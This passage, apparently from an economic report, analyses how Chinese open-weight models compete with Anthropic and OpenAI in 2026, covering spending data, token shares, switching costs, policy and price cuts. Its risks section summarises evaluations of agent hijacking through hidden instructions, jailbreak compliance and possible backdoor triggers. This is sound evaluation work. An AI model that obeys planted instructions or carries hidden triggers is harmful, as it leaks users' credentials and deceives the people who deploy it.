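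More companies may follow. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* found that 45 per cent of decision-makers at the largest companies thought their organisation was likely to shift more use to open-source or self-hosted models over the next 12 months. But 64 per cent thought their organisation was likely to spend more with its current providers, so some must have expected both. The question about open-source models covers American models as well as Chinese ones.

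### What companies pay for

Ramp, the corporate spending company, has data on the card and bill payments of more than 70,000 American businesses, according to TechInformed (2026), and 56 per cent of them paid for some kind of AI in July. Ramp's main measure is the share of businesses that pay a given supplier any amount.

Ramp measures Chinese models' share only indirectly, through payments to model-serving platforms, which sell access to many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In the table, the Anthropic and OpenAI figures are shares of all businesses, while the last column is a share of businesses that pay for AI.

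| Month of 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay a model-serving platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 4.5% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 5.8% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 6.4% |

The January figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and the April figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) gives the June figures and the January figures for the platforms. Fortune (2026) reported the platforms' share for July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gives the August figures, from which the two labs' July figures can be calculated. The June report also implies that both labs gained about seven points between April and May, which seems more likely to come from a revision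 of Ramp's data than from a single month of new customers.

The platforms' share is small but has grown by about two-fifths since January. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian notes that the platforms also sell closed models, so some of the 6.4 per cent may not use open ones at all. The measure probably also misses firms that use open models without paying these platforms. They can pay Amazon for Kimi K3, which 陈 reports went on sale through its cloud in September, or pay DeepSeek directly. *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reported that DeepSeek headed Ramp's list of "trending" suppliers in June, though a supplier can top such a list by growing fast from very few customers.

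Ramp found no sign that businesses on these platforms were dropping the American labs. In June, 93.2 per cent of these businesses also paid Anthropic and 85.8 per cent also paid OpenAI. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median business that pays for AI, and had risen by 21 per cent since May. Kharazian concluded that cheap models might be helping these firms do more with AI and didn't appear to be replacing OpenAI or Anthropic.

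The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A firm that cuts its monthly payment to Anthropic from $100,000 to $20,000 still counts as an Anthropic customer. The 21 per cent increase is in spending on all AI suppliers, so the firms' payments to Anthropic could have fallen. The group of firms on the platforms also changes from month to month.

The number of customers matters less than usual in this market because a few customers provide most of the revenue. According to 陈, Kharazian found that the top 1 per cent of customers account for about 80 per cent of business revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI, a higher concentration than in any software category Ramp tracks. If those customers moved half their spending elsewhere and the rest spent the same as before, the labs' business revenue would fall by about 40 per cent, but the share of firms paying them wouldn't change. The heaviest spenders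 also have the most to gain from routers and cheap models.

Ramp tracks spending by the firms that use AI most intensively. In the top 1 per cent, the median monthly spend per employee fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, a drop of 9.7 per cent. This is some evidence that the largest customers were cutting back, but one month's change may be misleading. Ramp first put the July figure at about $7,400, then raised it by nearly 8 per cent when late payments came in. A similar revision to August would reduce the fall to less than 3 per cent. Many engineers also take holidays in August.

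Kharazian attributes part of the decline to lower prices and part to customers switching to cheaper models from the same American companies. Some firms had made standard models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the default for all staff. The top models' share of tokens (Opus, Fable and Sol) fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent a few weeks later. He thinks open and Chinese models weren't driving these trends. A customer who moves from Fable to Sonnet pays Anthropic less, so the labs' sales can fall even if no one switches to a Chinese model.

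### Tokens and money

A seller's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending:

Cheap seller's share of spending = its share of tokens × its price ÷ blended price

The firm that gets 80 per cent of its output tokens from DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 20 per cent from Fable pays a blended price of $10.70, of which 70 cents, or 6.5 per cent, goes to DeepSeek.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what OpenRouter's 57 per cent could mean in dollars. If all the Chinese tokens came from one model and all the others from Fable, at July's output prices, the Chinese share of spending would be:

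| Chinese model | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57% | 2% |

Firms buy many of their American tokens for much less than Fable's price, which would make the Chinese share of spending larger. But the most popular Chinese models on OpenRouter are cheaper than any in the table. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash was the third most used model there in the November week, with 12.2 trillion tokens. When Z.ai announced the model in August, Fortune reported prices of 15 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Even if every token had been output, the week's bill would have been about $6 million. Customers send far more text than they receive, so the true figure was probably nearer $2 million. By comparison, Anthropic's expected pace of sales in the summer was almost $1 billion a week.

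Asplund estimates that cheap tokens also reduced OpenRouter's own earnings per token by about 60 per cent between March and July. TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* cites a report by Juniper Research, which sees two markets forming. Chinese models do best among customers who choose mainly on price, while American companies still lead among those who pay more for accuracy and reasoning.

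American labs can lose a lot of revenue even when Chinese models' share of spending is small. Suppose the firm in the example used to buy a billion output tokens a month from Anthropic for $50,000. After the switch, it pays Anthropic $10,000 and DeepSeek $696. Anthropic has lost $40,000 a month, and less than 2 per cent of that has gone to DeepSeek. The customer has kept the rest, so investors can't work out Anthropic's loss from DeepSeek's revenue.

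If Anthropic keeps a fifth of the firm's tokens, the firm's total use must grow fivefold for Anthropic to earn as much as before. If use doubles, Anthropic's sales to the firm still fall by 60 per cent. If Chinese models take 57 per cent of the tokens, use must grow to about 2.3 times its earlier level to keep Anthropic's sales unchanged.

### Studies of open models' share

Few economists have measured both tokens and spending. Nagle and Yue did so with OpenRouter's daily records for each model from May to September 2025. They estimated each model's revenue by multiplying its input and output tokens by the lowest price any host charged. They also matched the models to test scores from Artificial Analysis and LM Arena.

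Open models accounted for 20.7 per cent of the tokens processed in an average week but only 4.2 per cent of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost about 16 per cent as much as closed models and scored about 90 per cent as well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek earned more than any other maker of open models, but in the week of 14 September 2025 customers spent an estimated $76,000 on its models and $2.7 million on Anthropic's.

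Nagle and Yue also compared models with similar prices and test scores, and found that in July 2025 customers used open models 63 to 88 per cent less than closed ones. The result held in most versions of the analysis but lost statistical significance when they let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models. They don't interpret the gap as proof that customers were making a mistake. Trust in the supplier, the cost of switching and wariness of foreign models could all explain it, and they can't separate these causes with their data.

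To estimate what the gap was worth, the researchers looked for closed models that cost more and did worse on benchmarks than an open model available that week. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million input tokens and answered 67 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost 18 cents and answered 75 per cent. The researchers calculated that if customers had moved all their use of such closed models to the better and cheaper open ones, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70 per cent. A proportional saving on the estimated $35.1 billion that customers would spend on models through APIs in 2025 would be $24.8 billion.

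Applied to Bosa and Constantin's argument, the $24.8 billion is roughly the revenue closed labs would have risked losing if customers had chosen by price and test scores alone. Almost all the open models that accounted for the result were Chinese. But the estimate assumes that a platform with about 1 per cent of the market represents the rest, and that benchmarks measure what customers need. Some customers could also have saved money by switching to a cheaper closed model, such as Google's small Gemini models, which would have kept their spending with an American company.

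*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) adds records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenRouter's data leave out. It found an even larger price gap, with open models about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of equal measured ability. Open models still never reached 30 per cent of tokens, as whoisnnamdi emphasises in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. More firms were using several models, but most did the bulk of their work with one. Demirer and colleagues took this as a sign that firms were experimenting rather than permanently dividing their work among models.

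Both studies use data from before the changes of 2026. Since then, open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter has grown from about a fifth to more than two-thirds, by Tunguz's count. If these models still cost 16 per cent as much as closed ones, their share of spending there would have risen from 4 per cent to about 26 per cent. The real share could be much lower, because much of the growth has come from very cheap models. Even so, the reluctance Nagle and Yue observed in 2025 has weakened among OpenRouter's customers.

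### Work taken and work added

Chinese models do some work that no customer would have bought at American prices, so the American labs lose nothing by it. Token counts can't separate this work from work taken from the American labs, but the growth in total use gives some indication of the split. OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens in a week of November 2025 and 210 trillion in a week of November 2026. The three leading American models alone accounted for 19.2 trillion in the 2026 week, more than two and a half times the total for all models in the 2025 week. Juniper puts the American share at about 70 per cent in 2025 and 30 per cent in 2026. If both shares applied in those two weeks, American volume grew about twelvefold while the American share fell by more than half.

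Most of the Chinese growth therefore added to American use instead of replacing it. Part of the increase came from new customers joining OpenRouter, who may have moved some of their work from direct contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI. American models might also have grown faster without Chinese competition. An investor who had expected Anthropic to get most of the new work would count any such missed growth as a loss, even though no existing customer had left.

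*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took demand from competing models. A new model's use usually settled within weeks, and many apps used several models at once. The data predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so they can't show which kind of release those were, but they do show that use of a new model doesn't always replace use of an older one.

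In September, American businesses actually paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens across all kinds of tokens, according to Ramp's index. At that price, the 111 trillion tokens of the leading Chinese models used on OpenRouter in the November week would have cost about $76 million, or $3.9 billion over a year. As an estimate of what American labs lost, this is surely too high, because it assumes that all the work would have gone to other suppliers. If half of it would never have been done, the labs' combined loss is about $2 billion a year. Losses outside OpenRouter, through cloud companies, DeepSeek's own service and downloaded models, could be larger, but nobody has measured them.

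### Moves between Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest shifts in Ramp's records are between OpenAI and Anthropic. Between January and April 2026, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 19.5 to 34.4 per cent, while OpenAI's share fell from 35.9 to 32.3 per cent. Ramp reported that Anthropic had quadrupled its share of businesses in a year, while OpenAI's had hardly grown. By comparison, the model-serving platforms gained less than two percentage points among businesses that spend on AI between January and August.

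Anthropic's growth came only partly at OpenAI's expense. In January, 16 per cent of businesses paid both companies, up from 8 per cent, so most of Anthropic's customers at the time were also paying OpenAI. Many had added a second supplier before deciding whether to keep the first.

Developers on OpenRouter had spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks in a row, according to 陈. OpenAI then released GPT-6 at lower prices, and in the week of 7 to 13 September developers spent more on its models than on Anthropic's. Chinese models still led American ones in tokens that week, as they had for months.

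## What holds customers back from Chinese models

Developers who pay by the token can switch from Claude to a competing model by changing a few lines of configuration. Large companies switch much more slowly, as 陈 observes, because they have to repeat security assessments and rewrite workflows built around the old model. This is one reason Chinese models spread faster on OpenRouter than among American businesses generally.

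### The cost of switching

Connecting software to a new model is usually easy, since most sellers accept requests in a similar format. Getting equally good results takes more work. Engineers adjust a firm's prompts, the written instructions sent with each request, to suit one model. Another model may fail to follow an instruction, or return a table that the next program can't read. Engineers have to test the new model on the firm's own tasks, and the firm's legal and security staff have to approve the supplier.

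Most of these costs arise once, while the saving recurs every month:

Months to recover the cost = one-off cost of switching ÷ monthly saving

Suppose a firm moves 80 per cent of its tokens from Fable to V4-Pro, which at July's prices cuts its bill by 79 per cent. If the switch costs $100,000, a firm that was spending $10,000 a month needs almost 13 months to recover the money, and by then better models will be on sale. A firm that was spending $1 million a month recovers it in four days. Even if reviews and rewriting cost the bigger firm $2 million, it recovers that in two and a half months.

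Switching costs therefore protect the American labs least among the top 1 per cent of customers, who provide about 80 per cent of their business revenue. But they still delay the loss of that revenue. If the firm with the $1 million bill takes six months to approve V4-Pro, Anthropic collects $4.8 million that it would otherwise have lost.

Contracts hold some customers for longer. A firm that has promised to spend a set amount in return for a discount saves nothing by leaving before it has used up the commitment. But according to 陈, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that many of its large customers aren't bound by long-term contracts. They pay for what they use and can use less without breaking any agreement.

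A Chinese model also has to beat the cheap models a firm has already approved. At autumn prices, combining Fable with V4-Pro in the same proportions cost $9.58 per million output tokens outside peak hours, compared with $8.40 for Fable and OpenAI's Luna. A firm with an OpenAI contract that chose V4-Pro would have needed a new security review and paid more. The review requirement protects OpenAI in this case, but Anthropic loses the routine work whether the firm chooses Luna or V4-Pro.

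### Where the data goes

A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its prompts, including any customer records or code in them, to a company in China. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so any promise of confidentiality from DeepSeek offers limited protection. DeepSeek can also raise the price or close the account.

A company that runs downloaded weights on American servers avoids both problems. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data anywhere by themselves. Data can leave only through the software around the model, which the host or the customer controls.

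| Concern | Chinese company's own service | Chinese weights on an American host | Chinese weights on the firm's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who outside the firm receives the data | A company in China | The American host | Nobody |
| Who can cut off access | The Chinese company | The host, though others may sell the same model | Nobody outside the firm |
| Bias from training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
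| Weak resistance to attacks | Possible | Possible | Possible |

American cloud companies sell the arrangement in the middle column partly on these grounds. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers use many companies' models through one account. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Run MiniMax models on Amazon Bedrock*, which reproduces an Amazon post, says that the models run entirely on machines operated by Amazon and that their makers never see customers' content. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

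Keeping the data in America costs little. In November, the American host DeepInfra charged $2.60 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, 62 cents more than DeepSeek's off-peak price. That difference is small next to the $40 Anthropic charges for Fable. A firm that refuses to send data to China can still get most of the saving, so this objection on its own does little to protect Anthropic's sales.

The largest models are much harder for a firm to run on its own servers. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, another Amazon post, describes two ways to set up K3 on machines rented from Amazon. With either one, the customer still has to manage a cluster of expensive chips.

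### Risks that come with the weights

Some risks remain wherever the model runs. CAISI measured several of them in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, including agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average about 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American models tested. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

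When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These results predate V4, and CAISI has an interest in favourable results for American companies, but the gaps are large.

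How much these risks matter depends on the job. Bias about Taiwan could matter a great deal to a news agency, but it makes no difference to a firm that uses a model to sort receipts. Hijacking threatens agents that read messages from strangers and can also send money or change files. A firm might reasonably use a Chinese model to extract dates from its own documents but not to answer customers' emails.

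Hidden behaviour is harder to test for. A developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, and a buyer's tests would miss this unless they included the trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Customers can't inspect closed American models for such triggers either, but American suppliers are subject to American courts and regulators.

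Companies can reduce these risks. Thomson Reuters uses Alibaba's Qwen inside its own infrastructure and told Reuters, which it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" the model for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Amazon applies its own filters to Kimi models on Bedrock, including protection against malicious prompts, according to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese technology site. Filters are much cheaper than retraining, but they can't remove a bias or guarantee that an agent will ignore a well-disguised instruction.

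### Chinese models on American clouds

Large companies often buy AI through a cloud account they already have with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This spares them months of purchasing approvals, and the arrangement has been a major advantage for Anthropic. 陈 cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter came through cloud platforms. If a Chinese model is available through the same account, the customer can try it without signing a contract with a new supplier.

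Amazon had sold Chinese models on Bedrock for more than a year when some reports in July said that none of the three largest American clouds offered them. AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* dates DeepSeek-R1's arrival to March 2025. Amazon added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and models from MiniMax and Alibaba that December, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). It added another six in February, listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).

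| Date | Platform | Chinese models added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amazon Bedrock | DeepSeek-R1 |
| December 2025 | Amazon Bedrock | Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2, two Qwen models |
| February 2026 | Amazon Bedrock | Kimi K2.5, two versions of GLM 4.7, Qwen3 Coder Next, MiniMax M2.1, DeepSeek V3.2 |
| July 2026 | Microsoft Foundry, through Fireworks | Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | Amazon Bedrock | Kimi K3 |

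In July, Amazon lacked Kimi K3, the Chinese model closest to Fable. Microsoft's customers could get it by 30 July, three days after Moonshot released the weights. The hosting company Fireworks was offering it on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

In late August, Moonshot was still in early, direct talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over its share of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Amazon began selling K3 on 18 September, according to 陈. Three days later, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that Moonshot would receive a share of the revenue from these sales and was pursuing similar deals with other foreign cloud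 providers.

Amazon's delay in selling K3 probably had more to do with money than with security. Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January, according to AWS's *Kimi K2.5*, and Amazon was selling it two weeks later. Amazon took seven and a half weeks to start selling K3 after its weights were released. It had already accepted Moonshot as a supplier, but K3 was the model for which Moonshot demanded a large share of the revenue.

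Amazon is also a large shareholder in Anthropic and now sells Claude's competitors alongside Claude. Companies used to lean towards Claude because it was already available through their cloud accounts. That advantage has weakened considerably since September, although a bank may still need its own security staff to approve K3. 陈 compares the price of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, about 14 cents per million input tokens, with $4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

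### Congress and corporate reputations

Using a Chinese model can also draw political attention. The House inquiry began in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, the developer of Cursor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees asked where the models came from, how their makers had trained them and how American companies acquired them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

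None of that was illegal, and the committees had no penalty to impose. But the companies spent months answering questions about a choice they had made to save money, and Airbnb became more guarded. Its chief executive had praised Qwen in 2025 for being fast and cheap, but in November 2026 the company stressed that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

Trump administration officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. One aim was to discourage use of the models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear in November whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

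Disclosure would affect some companies much more than others. A consumer brand might give up a small saving to avoid a notice on its website. Lindy, which credits DeepSeek with savings in the millions, would have a strong reason to accept the embarrassment. The rule might also be hard to apply to products like Cursor's Composer, whose users may not know it began as a Chinese model.

### The dispute over restrictions

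The House committees mainly compare Chinese AI models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect low prices to lead to dependence on Chinese AI in a similar way. They point out that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that replacing a model can take months.

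The comparison is only partly convincing. Huawei's equipment needed parts and maintenance from Huawei, whereas a firm that has downloaded V4-Pro can keep using it whatever DeepSeek does. Firms that need each new generation are more likely to become dependent. Even they could move their work to an American model, although the switching costs that slow a move to Chinese models would also slow the move back.

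The committees also argue that Chinese developers are giving powerful hacking tools to anyone who wants them. They cite an unnamed American AI developer, which found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Because the Z.ai model's weights are public, an attacker can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In South Korea, someone breached several banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

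This is a serious argument against releasing such weights, but it gives little reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen. A rule on American companies' purchases would not have stopped the attacker in South Korea, who could still have downloaded the model. Beijing could do more about misuse by limiting what Chinese companies release. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models.

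In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) writes that downloadable weights could make a ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce, and that critics expect it to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks that controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Large cloud and hosting companies are an obvious candidate because few firms can run K3 without them, though many could run a smaller model on their own machines.

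Start-ups have the most to lose from a ban. Lindy's model costs would rise about tenfold if it had to return to Anthropic, although it could now try Luna instead. Curt Meinhold, founder of the digital legacy company LilyList, told Chan and O'Brien that more than 90 per cent of users don't need Mythos or Fable and want something "good enough". The House committees partly agree. They concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight model with the price and performance customers want, and their first recommendation is to build one.

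Large companies have lobbied too. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among the firms that signed an open letter supporting open models on 24 July. All three had commercial reasons. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, Microsoft's platform was about to offer K3, and Meta and Nvidia release open-weight models themselves. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies across industries benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

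### What American law allows

President Trump threatened in July to block access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged copying. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Reuters reported that, as of 20 November, American officials had not restricted or penalised Chinese AI companies over these models. A private American company could still download a Chinese model, buy access to it from a cloud company or use the maker's own service.

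Officials most often discussed using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods and technology. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* treated new listings of Chinese technology companies as almost certain. In October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the department had not listed any over copying. The accusations had meanwhile become more formal. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named six Chinese developers, as Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

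The list controls what Americans export to a company, so it doesn't by itself stop them from using weights the company has already published. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but Amazon added two Z.ai models to Bedrock in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 spread widely among American developers that summer. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying Axios, describes a listing as a measure that would effectively block American access to a company's models, though Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise. A listing could still make a Chinese lab's work harder by cutting off American supplies.

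Other measures have been narrower. Zhou describes government procurement bans, technical defences against copying and support for American competitors. Procurement bans don't reach most private firms, and Reuters found in September that even a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Congress also advanced a bill that month to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

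In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips (BIS, 2026). The rule is aimed at companies that get round the export controls by renting chips in third countries. It doesn't regulate which models American customers choose, but over time it could affect them more than a disclosure notice would, because a Chinese lab with fewer chips may have to charge more or release weaker models.

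### When American models become unavailable

Political risk also affects customers who choose American models. When the June export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline, Z.ai used the interruption in its marketing. Gordon reports that it announced GLM-5.2 with a post saying frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". The company was also courting governments that wanted to run models on domestic hardware.

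Downloaded weights protect these buyers from losing access to a model. A company in Singapore that builds a product on Fable can lose access because of a US government decision, and no one else can legally sell it Fable. If it runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines, neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily take the model away. The company might accept somewhat weaker answers in exchange, especially if it could use Fable for difficult work and keep GLM-5.2 as a backup.

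George Chen of the Asia Group told Gordon that the American restriction had "really backfired" because countries such as Singapore and India could no longer be sure of access. Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena said that restricting an American model could immediately create an opening for a Chinese one. The episode was short, and neither of them measured how many customers left. But a customer that sets up a second supplier after an interruption may well keep giving it business after the restriction ends.

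### How much a ban would protect sales

A complete American ban would probably add little directly to the labs' revenue, because much of the work would go to the cheapest American model. Suppose OpenAI's Luna had processed all 111 trillion tokens that the leading Chinese models handled on OpenRouter in one November week. At Luna's September prices, with one token in ten as output and no discount for stored input, OpenAI would have earned about $16 million that week, or $800 million over a year. That is less than 2 per cent of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic expected in July.

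An American ban would affect only some of that use, because OpenRouter has customers around the world. But it could also affect American companies that use Chinese models through cloud providers or on their own servers.

The effect on prices could be larger. If a ban let Anthropic charge 5 per cent more than it otherwise could, without losing customers, it would earn an extra $2.5 billion a year at July's pace of sales. Competition from OpenAI would still limit any increase. Customers abroad could also keep using the Chinese models, so Anthropic would still have to compete with those models on price there.

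## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded on price

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic lowered the price of almost every grade of model they sold. Closed labs had rarely done this before. In 2025, most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, according to Demirer and colleagues. In an average week, sellers changed the price of 10.5 per cent of open-model tokens but only 0.9 per cent of closed-model tokens.

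### Price changes from July to November

Anthropic's first concession was on subscriptions, and it left token prices unchanged. Because it was short of computing capacity, Anthropic had planned to withdraw Fable 5 from its flat-rate subscriptions and sell the model only by the token. In July OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale and suspended one of its limits on subscribers' use. Anthropic postponed the withdrawal, then abandoned it. From 20 July, subscribers to its Max and Team Premium plans could spend up to half their allowance on Fable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a dated record of AI prices on his blog, thought competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from Kimi K3, had made the original plan untenable.

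OpenAI made the first large cut in list prices on 30 July. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would cost 80 per cent less, and Terra, the middle one, 20 per cent less. The price of Sol, the largest, stayed the same. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI made the cuts three weeks after launch, while labs that cut prices usually wait months.

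Eleven days later, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. It had launched the model in June at an introductory $2 for input and $10 for output, and intended to charge $3 and $15 from September. Anthropic made the lower price permanent in a note dated 10 August in *Claude Sonnet 5*. It did not explain the decision, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. On 21 August OpenAI also cut the price of Sol, in a promotion lasting at least three months. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the cut to Amazon's customers.

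From September, most reductions came with new models. The table compares each new model's output price with that of the model it replaced.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Output price before | Output price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $15.00 (planned) | $10.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $20.00 |
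| September | GPT-6 Sol | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| September | GPT-6 Luna | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| By early October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $12.00 | $5.00 |
| About 10 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $50.00 | $40.00 |

The table leaves out cuts to the price of stored input, which matter most to firms that run agents. Forkast (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its September cut for Fable would save customers about 25 per cent on typical work and up to 45 per cent on agent work that rereads a lot of material. OpenAI cut Astra's price for stored input from $1 to 40 cents in November.

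Both companies also gave usage away. In October Anthropic began giving subscribers who paid $100, $200 or $500 a month the same amount in API credits. OpenAI copied the offer the same month. The credits made the subscription free for developers who would have bought that much API use anyway.

### Selling several grades of model

A lab that sells several grades of model can keep customers who want to spend less. In its July announcement, OpenAI suggested that firms use Sol to plan a programming job and Luna to write the code and run the tests. This is the planner-worker arrangement that Cursor tested, and in OpenAI's version both models are its own.

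When a customer moves work to one of a lab's cheaper models, the revenue the lab keeps depends on that model's price. Suppose a firm moves 80 per cent of its output from Fable 5.2, at $40 per million tokens, to a cheaper model. If it chooses DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Anthropic's revenue falls from $40 to $8 for every million tokens the firm uses. If it chooses Sonnet 5.5, which costs $10, Anthropic keeps $16. If it chooses Haiku 5.5, at 50 cents, Anthropic keeps $8.40, so the cheapest model directly protects little more revenue than losing the work to DeepSeek would. Its main value to Anthropic is that the firm has less reason to open an account with a competitor, which might later win the expensive 20 per cent too.

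Many of Anthropic's customers had never upgraded to Fable. In Ramp's July data, as relayed by Willison, Fable 5, the model with the $50 price in Constantin's headline, accounted for 8 per cent of businesses' spending on Anthropic, compared with 28 per cent for the older Opus 4.8. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, found Fable incredible but so expensive that his team began to think about "what work went where", and Opus was good enough for most of their code.

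OpenAI also sells a faster version of Sol at twice the standard price. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that she would like large customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. If OpenAI charged $5 for a finished job and then found a way to do it with half the tokens, it would keep the saving, which goes to the customer when OpenAI charges by the token.

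### Fewer tokens per job

Both labs' newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work, which would lower a customer's bill even if list prices stay the same. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 models work through tasks more directly and avoid repeating completed steps. It says Luna's cost per task is about 6 per cent of what models of similar ability cost a year earlier. On one test of professional work, OpenAI reports that Luna beat Fable 5 at nearly 99 per cent lower cost. That result looks unusual, since Fable 5 scored nine points higher than Luna on Artificial Analysis' broader index in July.

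Newer models don't always use fewer tokens. Anthropic changed how it splits text into tokens with Sonnet 5. In Willison's tests, the same English document used 42 per cent more tokens than with Sonnet 4.6, and a file of Python code used 28 per cent more. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 for input and $15 for output. Sonnet 5's list price was a third lower, but its price per word of English was only about 5 per cent lower. If the September increase had gone ahead, customers would have paid the Sonnet 4.6 price per token and 42 per cent more per word of English.

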